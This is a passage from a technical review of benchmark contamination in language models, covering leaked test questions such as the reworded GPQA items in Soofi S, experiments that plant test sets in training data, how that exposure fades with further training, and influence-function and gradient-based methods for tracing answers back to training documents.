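To check the first judge, the team labelled 190 pairs by hand. The judge caught at least 96% of the pairs they considered exact or equivalent, but missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which one task was only part of the other. It also wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of the pairs that weren't duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues describe their counts as lower bounds, because they searched only part of the corpus and the judge missed some duplicates. False alarms, however, raise the counts. If its errors are independent, a judge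 that wrongly flags 5.5% of unrelated texts will flag at least one text in a set of 100 more than 99% of the time. The CodeForces figure therefore depends heavily on the second judge.

Looking only at the closest match leaves much less room for such errors. By this measure, 28% of CodeForces items and about 90% of MBPP items had a duplicate. The MBPP result is therefore reliable. It is also unsurprising, because MBPP asks for routines that beginners learn, and any large collection of code will contain most of them.

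### The reworded GPQA questions

In July 2026, a German consortium released Soofi S, an open model with 30 billion weights, and outsiders found reworded test questions in its published training data. The questions came from GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, and included its Diamond subset. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) confirm and explain the leak in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*. The developers had deliberately added reworded practice questions from 25 benchmarks, in English and German. GPQA has no practice questions, and its test questions are in a single file with the default label "train". The developers' software chose files by label, so it included GPQA's test questions.

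Nobody noticed the exposure during training because the GPQA Diamond score rose without a sudden jump, from 32.3% to 43.4% over the last part of pretraining, and other scores rose too. Over the same period, scores rose by 9.0 points on MMLU's science and maths questions and by 18.3 points on HumanEval, a Python benchmark.

The developers withdrew the GPQA scores and did not estimate the inflation, but it can be roughly gauged by comparing Soofi S with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture and different training data. According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), Soofi S originally led Nemotron by 9.6 points on GPQA Diamond, but by only 1.1 on MMLU's science and maths questions and 1.2 on ARC-Challenge, another science test. Several points of inflation would explain the larger lead on GPQA, although other differences in the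 training data could account for some of it.

Droste and colleagues now check each dataset against an approved list of genuine training questions, which would have prevented the leak. They have also added an n-gram search for test items, but it would probably have missed these because they were reworded and half of the leaked material was translated into German.

### Training on duplicates of half a benchmark

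To measure what duplicates add to a score, Spiesberger and colleagues split each benchmark in half at random. They trained Olmo 3 7B on duplicates of one half, then tested it on the original questions from both. MuSR's stories come from logic trees, so the team could make semantic duplicates by creating a new story from the same tree, sometimes after changing clues that didn't affect the answer. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote worked solutions for Olmo to learn from. As controls, the team used different tests of related skills: TrueDetective for MuSR, ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic and HumanEval for MBPP.

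| Training data | Accuracy on the trained half (%) | Accuracy on the other half (%) | Control (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR: no extra training | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR: exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR: semantic duplicates (most altered) | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic: no extra training | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic: exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic: semantic duplicates (reworded) | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
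| MBPP: no extra training | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP: exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP: semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by as much as 22 points, and it rose equally on the trained half and the other half. Very little of that gain can be memorisation, which would have helped only with the mysteries in the training data. By contrast, training on exact copies of MBPP tasks added 16.6 points on the trained half and 2.4 on the other, so about 14 of the 16.6 points depended on having trained on those particular tasks.

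Spiesberger and colleagues call the MuSR result shallow generalisation because TrueDetective scores didn't change, though they acknowledge that this is weak evidence. Guessing scores about 24% on TrueDetective, and Olmo 3 stayed at 28% throughout, so the test may have been too hard to show an improvement. ARC-Challenge is a poor match for ZebraLogic because its questions are about science. ZebraLogic is also a difficult case because Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of it.

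The semantic duplicates of MBPP don't fit the pattern. They raised the HumanEval score by 11.7 points, more than the 7.2 they added on unseen MBPP tasks. The HumanEval gain is about 2.2 standard errors and the MBPP gain about 1.5, so neither is very precise. The simplest explanation is that the model got better at Python. The duplicates included up to five wordings and five different solutions for each task, which is a reasonable way to teach programming.

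It is also unclear whether any murder mysteries would have raised the MuSR score, or only duplicates of test items. The team trained on the texts in the corpus most similar to MuSR, and accuracy barely changed, but none of those texts resembled a MuSR problem, so the result doesn't answer the question. A better comparison would train on new mysteries with different logic trees. If those raised the score just as much, the gain would be due to practice at the type of question and have little to do with leaked content.

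The team also tried a more realistic dose of duplicates. For MBPP, about 40% of the closest 0.1% of matches were duplicates, or $0.4\times0.001$, which is 4 in every 10,000 training examples for each test item. They applied this rate to MuSR by taking 10,000 ordinary examples and replacing 500 of them with four duplicates of each of 125 mysteries. After ten passes through the data, Olmo 3 and two Qwen models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 mysteries than the same models trained without duplicates. Part of the gap for Olmo 3 arose because the model trained without duplicates fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes. The dose is realistic for a single item, but murder mysteries made up 5% of the contaminated data and none of the clean data.

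### A comparison that misses the gain

On MuSR, comparing exposed items with clean ones would have missed nearly all of the inflation. Exposing the model to exact copies of half the benchmark raised its overall score by about 21.6 points. The exposed half scored only 0.6 points higher than the clean half, so a tester comparing the two would estimate that exposure added 0.3 points to the overall score.

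The usefulness of matched training runs depends on what the tester compares. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) uses five pairs of runs with the same starting weights, background text and order, and adds items from SQuAD, a reading benchmark, to the training data of one run in each pair. It measures the gap between exposed and held-out items in the contaminated run, minus the same gap in the clean run. This subtraction removes differences in difficulty, but it also removes any gain that extends to the held-out items. Comparing the two runs' scores on the whole benchmark would keep that gain.

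### Planting the MATH test set in pretraining

Fine-tuning concentrates duplicates at the end of training, whereas a leak on the web is mixed in with billions of other tokens. To imitate a web leak, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, planted between 1 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set in the pretraining data of models with 34 to 344 million weights. The test set has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. They trained a separate model for each number of copies, and replaced ordinary text with the copies so that the total amount of training stayed the same.

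Models trained on ten or fewer copies of the test set did about as badly as those trained on none. Accuracy rose sharply at around 100 copies. The test set is about 1.4 million tokens long and the largest model trained on about 6.9 billion tokens, so 100 copies made up 2% of its training data. It is hard to imagine a leak of that size happening by accident. Larger models benefited more from the same number of copies.

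The gains came from memorisation. When the team reworded the problems or changed their numbers, accuracy never exceeded 0.04%, even for models trained with 316 copies. But models trained without any copies also scored close to zero, so the experiment can't show how a leak affects a model that can already do some of the maths.

Loss responded much sooner than accuracy. For each number of copies, the team fitted the loss on the test set as

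$$L(C)=E+C_0\,C^{-\alpha},$$

where $C$ is the computation used in training and $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation. Without any copies, $E$ was 3.594. A single copy took almost every model below that, which Schaeffer and colleagues interpret as being worth more than infinite computation on clean text. This relies on extrapolating a curve from five small models. It is also a result about the probability of the reference solutions, and models with one copy still couldn't write those solutions out.

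Further training on fresh text reduced the effect of the copies. It lowered test loss for clean models and raised it for heavily contaminated ones. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems also helped models that had seen fewer than ten copies and hurt those that had seen more. The contaminated models were still learning from the new problems, since their loss on altered test problems fell in 14 of 17 conditions, but they were also forgetting the memorised solutions, which had a larger effect on test loss.

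### Temperature and the length of the solution

Temperature sets how much randomness goes into choosing each token. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut accuracy by a factor of up to 40 in heavily contaminated models, compared with about two in models with ten copies or fewer.

Recitation is fragile because one wrong token can take the model off the stored text. If each token had a 99% chance of being right, a model would get through a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token one only 2% of the time. In the experiments the chance of a correct token usually improved as the solution went on. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the loss at token $t$ as $E+A\,t^{-\alpha}$, with new values of $E$ and $\alpha$, so the probability of reciting all $T$ tokens is roughly

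$$P(T)\approx\exp\!\Big(-E(T-1)-\frac{A}{1-\alpha}\big(T^{1-\alpha}-1\big)\Big).$$

If $E$ is clearly above zero, this probability falls exponentially with length. If $E$ is near zero and $\alpha$ is below 1, it falls more slowly but still approaches zero. If $E$ is near zero and $\alpha$ is above 1, it levels off at $\exp(-A/(\alpha-1))$, and the model can recite solutions of any length. For instance, $A=0.5$ and $\alpha=1.5$ would give a 37% chance however long the solution.

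Raising the sampling temperature makes a model less able to reproduce memorised solutions. In the largest model with 316 copies, going from 0 to 1 cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and eliminated almost all of it on 400-token solutions. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest using temperature as a test for contamination, but a tester would need a clean model for comparison, because randomness also lowers accuracy on problems that a model solves by reasoning.

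### How exposure fades

Ten copies of MATH in the training data added almost nothing to the score, but Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) found in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* that four copies could add 15 points to a multiple-choice score. Much of this difference probably comes from the type of test, since a small shift in probability can change which of a few short options a model picks, while a MATH answer requires a whole solution.

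Bordt and colleagues planted questions from seven benchmarks in training data between 4 and 144 times and kept 10,000 questions out for comparison. A 774-million-weight model got 49.2% of the held-out questions right and 64.8% of those it had trained on four times. It had trained on about 20 tokens per weight, which the Chinchilla rule recommends as the best use of a fixed amount of computation. Recent models usually train on far more. When the team trained a 124-million-weight model on 15 times the Chinchilla amount, 12 copies of a question made no detectable difference to accuracy.

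This happens because the model forgets the questions as it trains on more text. In another run, the team planted all the copies in one early stretch of training and then continued with clean text. After about five more Chinchilla amounts, even questions with 144 copies had lost their advantage. The later text had to be new to have this effect, since repeating the same 100 million tokens left some of the advantage in place. Questions spread evenly through training left the strongest traces, stronger than those concentrated near the end.

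In a larger model, OLMo 7B, adding four copies of four benchmarks partway through training raised accuracy by an average of 17 points. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared, and the advantage on two of the benchmarks was no longer statistically significant. About two points remained on each of the other two.

Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step, is part of the explanation. If $\gamma_i$ is the learning rate at step $i$ and $\lambda$ is the decay setting, the share of an update from step $t_1$ still directly present at step $t_2$ is

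$$w=\prod_{i=t_1+1}^{t_2}(1-\gamma_i\lambda).$$

With a learning rate of $\gamma=0.0003$ and weight decay of $\lambda=0.1$, about 5% of an update is left after 100,000 steps. By this measure, OLMo 7B has probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. The measure is only a rough guide because early updates also influence later ones. In the paper's experiments, models forgot faster than the formula implied.

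### Dose and timing

Leaked test items can therefore raise a score a great deal or hardly at all. Schaeffer, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Contamination Paradox*, propose that the effect depends on the model's capacity, meaning its number of weights, and its incentive, meaning how much memorising the test would reduce the training loss. The incentive depends on the dose, which is the proportion of training tokens that come from the benchmark. Four copies of 10,000 of the multiple-choice questions come to about 2 million tokens, a dose of 0.013% in the 15.5 billion tokens that the 774-million-weight model trained on. In 15 times as much text, the same copies would be a dose of under 0.001%.

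This accounts well for the effects of model size, number of copies and length of training. *The Contamination Paradox* accounts less well for the order of the training data, since moving the copies to another part of the corpus doesn't change the dose, yet Bordt and colleagues found that position matters. Position may matter a lot in real leaks. Olmo 3 trained on the ZebraLogic puzzles in its final stage, and Soofi S trained on the reworded GPQA questions in the last quarter of pretraining, so neither model had much fresh text afterwards to cause forgetting.

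### When post-training reopens the gap

The effect of leaked test items on scores can also return after it has faded. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) trained four Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models, with 0.5 to 4 billion weights, on another 25 billion tokens each. In one version of each model, they mixed five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test sets into the first 2 billion tokens. The contaminated models' scores jumped and then fell, and by the end of this training there was little or no consistent difference from the clean versions.

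They then trained both versions on the benchmarks' practice questions, without any test items, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. The contaminated models again scored higher, by more than 2 points in almost every case and by at most 4.

These differences are small. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so with accuracy around 60% the standard error of the difference between two independent scores is about 1.9 points. The error bars also leave out variation between training runs. The best evidence that the differences are real is that nearly all of them have the same sign, across two model families and two benchmarks.

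The MATH experiments seem to conflict with Kocyigit and Yildirim's results, since fine-tuning made heavily contaminated models worse. Those models could still recite solutions when fine-tuning began, so it could weaken that ability. In Kocyigit and Yildirim's models, the advantage from contamination had already faded, and training on similar questions may have made what remained easier to use.

After supervised fine-tuning, the contaminated models were ahead only on the leaked benchmarks, and for maths this advantage grew with model size. After reinforcement learning, they were also somewhat ahead on the control benchmarks, GSMPlus for maths and HumanEval for code. Kocyigit and Yildirim take this as a sign that reinforcement learning turned the leaked material into a broader skill. But memorising GSM8K could also help a model on GSMPlus, which consists of edited GSM8K problems. The gain on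 HumanEval is better evidence of generalisation because its tasks aren't edited versions of MBPP's.

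## Computing how much each training document influenced an answer

Planting test items in training data shows how exposure affects models that researchers train for the purpose. For an existing model, a tester would like to know how one answer would have changed if one document had been missing from the corpus. Retraining the model without that document usually costs far too much, but influence functions can estimate the change without retraining. They date from 1970s statistics, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to neural networks.

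### Deriving the influence function

The derivation uses the gradient and the Hessian of the loss. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. The Hessian is a square table giving the rate at which each slope changes as each weight increases.

Training on $n$ documents $z_1,\dots,z_n$ looks for the weights $\hat\theta$ that make the average loss $R(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_i L(z_i,\theta)$ as small as possible. At that minimum every slope is zero, so $\nabla R(\hat\theta)=0$. Now let one document $z$ count slightly more, by an amount $\varepsilon$. The best weights become

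$$\hat\theta_\varepsilon=\arg\min_\theta\big[R(\theta)+\varepsilon L(z,\theta)\big],$$

and the slopes must be zero there too:

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\varepsilon)+\varepsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\varepsilon)=0.$$

Write $\Delta$ for the move from the old weights to the new ones. If the move is small, the gradient of $R$ at the new weights is about $H\Delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian of $R$, because it was zero at the old weights. The document's own gradient stays close to its old value, $g_{\text{doc}}$. So $H\Delta+\varepsilon g_{\text{doc}}\approx0$, which gives

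$$\Delta\approx-\varepsilon H^{-1}g_{\text{doc}}.$$

Multiplying this move by the slopes of the test loss, $g_{\text{test}}$, gives the change in the test loss. Per unit of extra weight on the document, it is

$$I=-\,g_{\text{test}}^{\top}H^{-1}g_{\text{doc}}.$$

A negative $I$ means that extra weight on the document lowers the test loss, so the document helped. Removing the document corresponds to $\varepsilon=-1/n$ and changes the test loss by about $-I/n$. Many papers flip the sign so that helpful documents score above zero. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) adds a minus sign, while *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) measures the effect on the log-probability of an answer, which rises when the loss falls.

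### An example with two weights

Suppose a model has two weights, with curvature 4 along the first and 1 along the second, so $H=\mathrm{diag}(4,1)$. The gradient is $(2,1)$ for the test question, $(2,0)$ for document A and $(0,1)$ for document B.

A and B have equal influence on the test loss once curvature is included, although the simplest comparison, the dot product of each document's gradient with the test gradient, gives 4 for A and 1 for B. Extra weight $\varepsilon$ on A moves only the first weight, where the curvature is 4, by $-2\varepsilon/4=-0.5\varepsilon$. The test loss has slope 2 along that weight, so it changes by $-\varepsilon$. Extra weight $\varepsilon$ on B moves the second weight by $-\varepsilon$, and the test loss has slope 1 there, so it also changes by $-\varepsilon$. Both influences are therefore $-1$. If the curvature along the first weight were 8, B would have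 more influence than A. With 1,000 training documents, removing either A or B would raise the test loss by about 0.001.

Koh and Liang describe the curvature term, the Hessian, as the resistance of the other training examples. Moving the weights in a sharply curved direction would raise the loss on many of those examples, so one document can't move them far that way. When Koh and Liang left out the Hessian for a model that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s, every training image with the same label as the test image looked helpful, although many were harmful.

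The formula also gives little influence to any document that the model already predicts almost perfectly, because the gradient for that document is close to zero. This is a problem when looking for memorised text, which the model often predicts this well.

### Damping, and what the estimate then means

The derivation assumes that training reached a single lowest point of the loss. Language models don't reach one, because their developers stop training while the loss is still falling and because many different settings of the weights would fit the data equally well. The curvature can then be zero or negative in some directions, which makes $H^{-1}$ undefined or misleading.

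The usual fix is damping, which adds a small constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction. Grosse and colleagues also replace $H$ with the Gauss-Newton Hessian $G$, an approximation whose curvature is never negative, so they invert $G+\lambda I$. They set $\lambda$ in each layer to a tenth of the average curvature. In the two-weight example, $\lambda$ would be 0.25, and the influences would become $-4/4.25\approx-0.94$ for A and $-1/1.25=-0.80$ for B. With a very large $\lambda$, the ranking would again match the ranking by raw dot products.

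Damping also changes the question that the estimate answers. With $\theta^s$ the weights of the finished model, $h(\theta,x_i)$ its output on training text $x_i$ and $D$ a measure of how far that output has shifted, the damped formula approximates the movement of

$$\theta(\varepsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_i D\big(h(\theta,x_i),h(\theta^s,x_i)\big)+\varepsilon L(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2.$$

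The estimate describes how the finished model would change if it learned a little more from document $z$ while its other outputs and its weights stayed close to where they were. Grosse and colleagues call this the proximal Bregman response function. It does not measure how the model would have turned out had it never trained on $z$. If an early document helped the model develop an ability that later training built on, the estimate would probably miss that contribution.

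### K-FAC and EK-FAC

A model with a billion weights has a Hessian with $10^{18}$ entries, which is too large to store or invert. Koh and Liang avoided building it by approximating $H^{-1}g_{\text{test}}$ in many small steps. This can take thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient, and must be repeated for every test question.

K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) instead finds a compact form for the curvature. It treats the layers of the model as unrelated to one another. Within a layer that turns $M$ inputs $a$ into $P$ outputs $s$, the gradient for each weight is an input multiplied by the slope of the loss at an output. K-FAC assumes that the inputs vary independently of those slopes, written $\mathcal{D}s$, so the layer's curvature splits into two much smaller tables:

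$$G_\ell\approx A\otimes S,\qquad A=\mathbb{E}[aa^\top],\qquad S=\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{D}s\,\mathcal{D}s^\top].$$

The symbol $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of $A$ by the whole of $S$. Such a product can be inverted by inverting its two factors separately. If $V$ is a gradient arranged as a $P \times M$ table, the corrected gradient is $S^{-1}VA^{-1}$. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full curvature table has $10^{12}$ entries, while $A$ and $S$ together have 2 million.

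The independence assumption is crude. EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, keeps the principal directions that K-FAC finds but measures the curvature along each of them from the gradients themselves. With $Q$ the table of directions and $\Lambda$ the measured curvatures,

$$(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\approx Q(\Lambda+\lambda I)^{-1}Q^\top.$$

This costs one extra number per weight, a million in the example, and makes damping easy because $\lambda$ simply adds to each curvature.

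Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC on models with up to 52 billion weights, though only for the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of a transformer's weights. To check it, they computed the response function directly on several small datasets and approximated it for a language model with 810 million weights. EK-FAC's scores correlated with these values about as well as the step-by-step method's did, with far less computation, and better than raw dot products did. This is good evidence that EK-FAC approximates the damped formula, but it doesn't test whether the formula predicts what retraining would do.

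### Storing a gradient for every document

Besides handling the curvature, the method needs a gradient for every candidate document. Computing these for a whole corpus takes about as much compute as pretraining. Grosse and colleagues tried keeping only the 10,000 documents that shared the most distinctive words with the question, but they warn that this biases the results because it excludes documents related to the question in content but not in wording. As an alternative, they compressed the gradients of the test questions so that they could hold hundreds in memory and compare them all with each training gradient in a single pass.

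A tester who expects more questions later would rather compress the training gradients and store them. LoGra, the method in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (2024), does this by projection. It takes each layer's gradient, which is a table of numbers, and multiplies it by a small matrix on each side to shrink both dimensions. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 entries could shrink to 64 by 64, reducing nearly 17 million numbers to 4,096. Dot products between the shrunken tables approximate those between the originals.

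Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, use an equivalent projection in TrackStar, which searched the whole training corpus of a model with 8 billion weights. The compressed gradient of a text $z$ is

$$G(z)=R^{-1/2}\,P_d\,\frac{\nabla L(z)}{\sqrt V},$$

and the score of a document is the cosine between its $G$ and that of the question. Dividing by $\sqrt V$ scales each weight's slope by its typical size, which the training software has already recorded. $P_d$ is a random projection down to 65,536 numbers. $R$ corrects for the curvature that remains, and Chang and colleagues estimate it partly from the test questions. This reduces the effect of whatever the questions have in common, such as a shared template, so that the search doesn't fill up with documents that merely resemble the template.

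Taking the cosine stops long documents with large gradients from dominating the results. However, a TrackStar score then no longer predicts how much the loss would change, so it can rank documents but can't by itself estimate score inflation. The method also needs a lot of storage, with the index for 365 million documents taking up 87 terabytes.

Small tests can make such methods look better than they are. TRAK, an earlier gradient method, scored 0.401 on a standard measure of search quality (1 is perfect) when it had to find the right sentence among 300 candidates, but only 0.001 when it had to search 19.6 million.

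### STRIDE

*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effects of groups of documents without using weight gradients. It assigns each training document to several random groups. If the effects of documents add up, the measured group effects $y$ and the unknown individual influences $w$ satisfy $y\approx Mw$, where $M_{ki}$ is 1 if document $i$ belongs to group $k$ and 0 otherwise.

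There are far fewer groups than documents, so many sets of influences would fit the measurements. STRIDE chooses one in which few documents matter. Suppose there are six documents and four groups, with each document in a different pair of groups. If groups 1 and 2 each lower the test loss by 0.5 and the other two leave it unchanged, the simplest explanation is that the one document in both groups 1 and 2 has an influence of 0.5.

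Retraining the model for every group would still be expensive. STRIDE imitates the effect of a group with a small correction to the finished model's predictions:

$$\tilde o_k(x)=o_x+B(h_x)\,a_k.$$

Here $o_x$ holds the model's raw scores for each possible next token, $h_x$ is its internal state at one layer, $B$ is a small network shared by all groups and $a_k$ is a small matrix for group $k$. Training the correction rewards better predictions on the group's own documents and penalises changes elsewhere. It also encourages the group effects to add up. For a new test question, STRIDE applies each correction in turn, records the drop in loss as $y_k$, and solves

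$$\hat w=\arg\min_w\;\tfrac12\lVert y-Mw\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1.$$

The last term penalises the total size of the influences, which sets most of them to exactly zero. The largest setting used 1,000 groups for about 11.4 million training examples. With the largest model, a typical question had about 56 influential examples.

The method never fits its corrections to retrained models, so it doesn't guarantee that they approximate retraining well. It also assumes that the effects of individual documents add up, which is doubtful when the corpus contains several copies of a benchmark question. The influence function has the same weakness, because it gives identical copies identical scores and predicts that removing two will have exactly twice the effect of removing one.

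### Comparing the scores with retraining

The most direct way to check an influence estimate is to remove a training example, retrain the model and compare the actual change in test loss with the predicted one. Koh and Liang did this for a logistic regression on handwritten digits, where the predictions matched closely. They also did it for a small neural network with 2,616 weights that had not finished training, where the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86 over the 100 most influential examples.

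For language models, the effect of one document is usually too small to measure, so researchers remove many at once. The linear datamodeling score works like this. Researchers train models on random parts of the data, add up the attribution scores of the documents in each part to predict how well that model will do on a question, and compute the rank correlation between predictions and results. (A rank correlation is 1 when two lists have the same order and about 0 when they are unrelated.) Dagli and colleagues report these averages over 500 questions for a model with 1.38 billion weights:

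| Method | Rank correlation with retraining |
|---|---|
| STRIDE | 0.167 |
| GTE (similarity of text embeddings) | 0.128 |
| LoGra | 0.114 |
| TF-IDF (shared words) | 0.089 |

STRIDE had the highest correlation, 0.167, and took 9.9 hours, against an estimated 52 for LoGra. That correlation is still weak, and simply comparing the texts with an embedding model scored higher than LoGra. Some of the shortfall is due to chance differences between training runs on the same data.

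Other methods follow the training run step by step, which avoids assuming that training has finished. Suppose a document enters at step $t^*$ of a run with $T$ steps and learning rates $\eta_t$. The estimated rise in test loss from leaving it out of that step is

$$\eta_{t^*}\,g_{\text{test}}^{\top}\Big[\prod_{t=t^*+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_tH_t)\Big]g_{\text{doc}}.$$

Each later training step shrinks the document's effect, and does so fastest in directions where the loss curves sharply. With a learning rate of 0.1, another 20 steps leave 12% of the effect where the curvature is 1 and 82% where it is 0.1. Bordt and colleagues' formula for forgetting through weight decay has the same form.

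Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, trace the largest avoidable error to the formula's assumption of plain gradient descent. Developers train nearly all modern models with AdamW, which rescales each weight's updates and carries momentum from one step to the next. Deng and colleagues derived a version of the formula for AdamW and compared both versions with retraining. For GPT-2, further trained on Wikipedia text, the rank correlation rose from 0.37–0.48 to 0.73–0.84, depending on the learning rate. For Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuned on instructions, it rose from 0.16–0.33 to 0.28–0.67.

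These figures are much higher than STRIDE's 0.167, but they come from a narrower test, in which the retrained run leaves one example out of a single step and keeps everything else the same. The remaining error grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps left in training. The method should therefore be more reliable for test items that leaked late in training, as they did with Olmo 3 and Soofi S, than for those that leaked near the start.

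Removing only the highest-scoring documents is a more practical test, since testers mostly want to know whether those documents matter. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes how Coalson and colleagues used EK-FAC to find the documents behind toxic output from a small Pythia model. Removing the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by only 10% at most, partly because common function words and stray tokens in harmless text had raised the scores of many documents. A method that scored short passages instead of whole documents reduced toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level.

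### Documents that state a fact and documents that move the model

Any attribution method has to compete with plain word search, which is much cheaper. The standard version, BM25, ranks documents by how many of the question's words they contain and gives rare words more weight. In the form that Grosse and colleagues use, a word found in $c$ of $C$ documents has weight

$$\log\!\Big(\frac{C-c+0.5}{c+0.5}+1\Big).$$

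In a corpus of a million documents, a word that appears in 100 of them has a weight of 9.2, and a word that appears in half the documents has a weight of 0.7. BM25 does not use the model.

Chang and colleagues compared BM25 with TrackStar on 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located. Every method searched all the C4 web pages used to train the 8-billion-weight model. The first measure was the average of $1/r$, where $r$ is the position of the first retrieved document that a second language model judged to state the fact. The second measured each document's effect on the model. The team trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved document and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer, then averaged this change over the top ten documents.

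| Method | Finds documents that state the fact | Change in the answer's probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | +0.83 |
| Gecko (text embeddings) | 0.636 | +0.54 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.003 | +0.04 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.252 | +1.95 |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | +2.11 |

BM25 was twice as good at finding documents that state the fact, but TrackStar's documents had two and a half times as much effect on the model. Poor examples from BM25 don't fully explain the difference, because in a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, those known to state the fact raised the probability by 0.52 points, while those TrackStar retrieved raised it by 0.90.

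Many of the documents that influenced the model's answers support a guess without stating the fact. When asked where the runner Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answered Addis Ababa, but the document TrackStar ranked as most influential was about a different Alemayehu, a professor of political science in California. The model may have relied on a link between Ethiopian names and the Ethiopian capital. Other influential documents named the answer without mentioning the subject, which makes that answer more likely in general. Some were noise, such as a podcast listing that ranked first for a question about Cadillac.

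The training-step measure favours gradient methods, because the step follows a gradient. That advantage alone doesn't guarantee a high score, as the dot product's 0.04 shows. A more serious limitation is that the measure captures what the finished model can still learn from a document. If the model has already learned a fact thoroughly from a page, another training step on that page may barely change the fact's probability. Chang and colleagues suspect something like this for the most common facts, for which TrackStar found fewer documents that stated the answer than for moderately common ones.

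Word search is therefore the better starting point for a tester looking for leaked answers, because it finds more of them, but it can't show whether a leaked page affected the answer. As models grew and trained for longer, however, the two kinds of ranking became more similar, and TrackStar found more documents that state the fact.

### Why copies and similar wording confuse the scores

Gradient methods sometimes beat word search, as they did against BM25 on DATE-LM, a benchmark for attribution methods. The reason is hard to identify because such benchmarks differ in their documents, questions and tasks all at once. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, built a test called CATT that let them change one thing at a time. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, for example that a made-up function always returns a certain value, so only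 their own documents could have taught the model the answer. They then asked about each fact in wording that none of those documents used.

If $N$ documents taught a fact, recall is the share of them that appear among a method's top $N$. With one document per fact, TRAK's recall was about 0.9 and EK-FAC's was 0.70. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, TRAK's recall fell below 0.1 and EK-FAC's fell to 0.45. Adding documents phrased like the question but about other functions reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero and lowered EK-FAC's too. LoGra, TrackStar and the other gradient methods stayed below 0.35 in every setting. RepSim, a method from *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2025) that compares the model's internal states, stayed below 0.35 in most settings. BM25 did well in every setting, but the test suited it because each function had a unique name that appeared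 in both the question and the right documents.

Yu and colleagues trace much of the failure to the way the methods combine tokens. Only a few tokens in a document carry the fact, and averaging over all the others drowns them out. The usual loss makes this worse. If the model gives a token probability $p$, then

$$\nabla L_{\text{usual}}=(1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}},\qquad L_{\text{log-odds}}=-\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

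The factor $1-p$ is 0.5 for a token the model predicts with 50% confidence and 0.01 for one it predicts with 99% confidence. A token the model has learned well therefore contributes almost nothing to the score, even when that token is the answer.

The remedy is to compute the gradients with the log-odds loss and to average only the highest-scoring tokens. In one setting with distractors and 50 documents per fact, plain gradient dot products had a recall of 0.01. Averaging only the top ten tokens raised it to 0.30, changing the loss alone raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00.

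Yu and colleagues checked this large gain on an invented task against an existing set of facts from Wikipedia. They removed the documents that each method ranked highest, retrained the model and measured how far its accuracy on the facts fell, averaging over eight retraining runs. At the largest removal, accuracy fell by 8% for TRAK and 30% for EK-FAC with the original scores. It fell by 40% for TRAK with the log-odds loss, and by 46% for EK-FAC with both changes. The choice of tokens made little difference here, so the loss seems to be the more general improvement.

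### Attribution as a contamination detector

Leaked benchmark questions are a hard case for these methods because popular questions have many copies and a model that has memorised an answer predicts it with high confidence. To test this, Dagli and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on web text mixed with 100 copies each of some problems from the MATH benchmark of competition problems. The fine-tuned models solved between 82% and 90% of the leaked problems and about 10% of the others.

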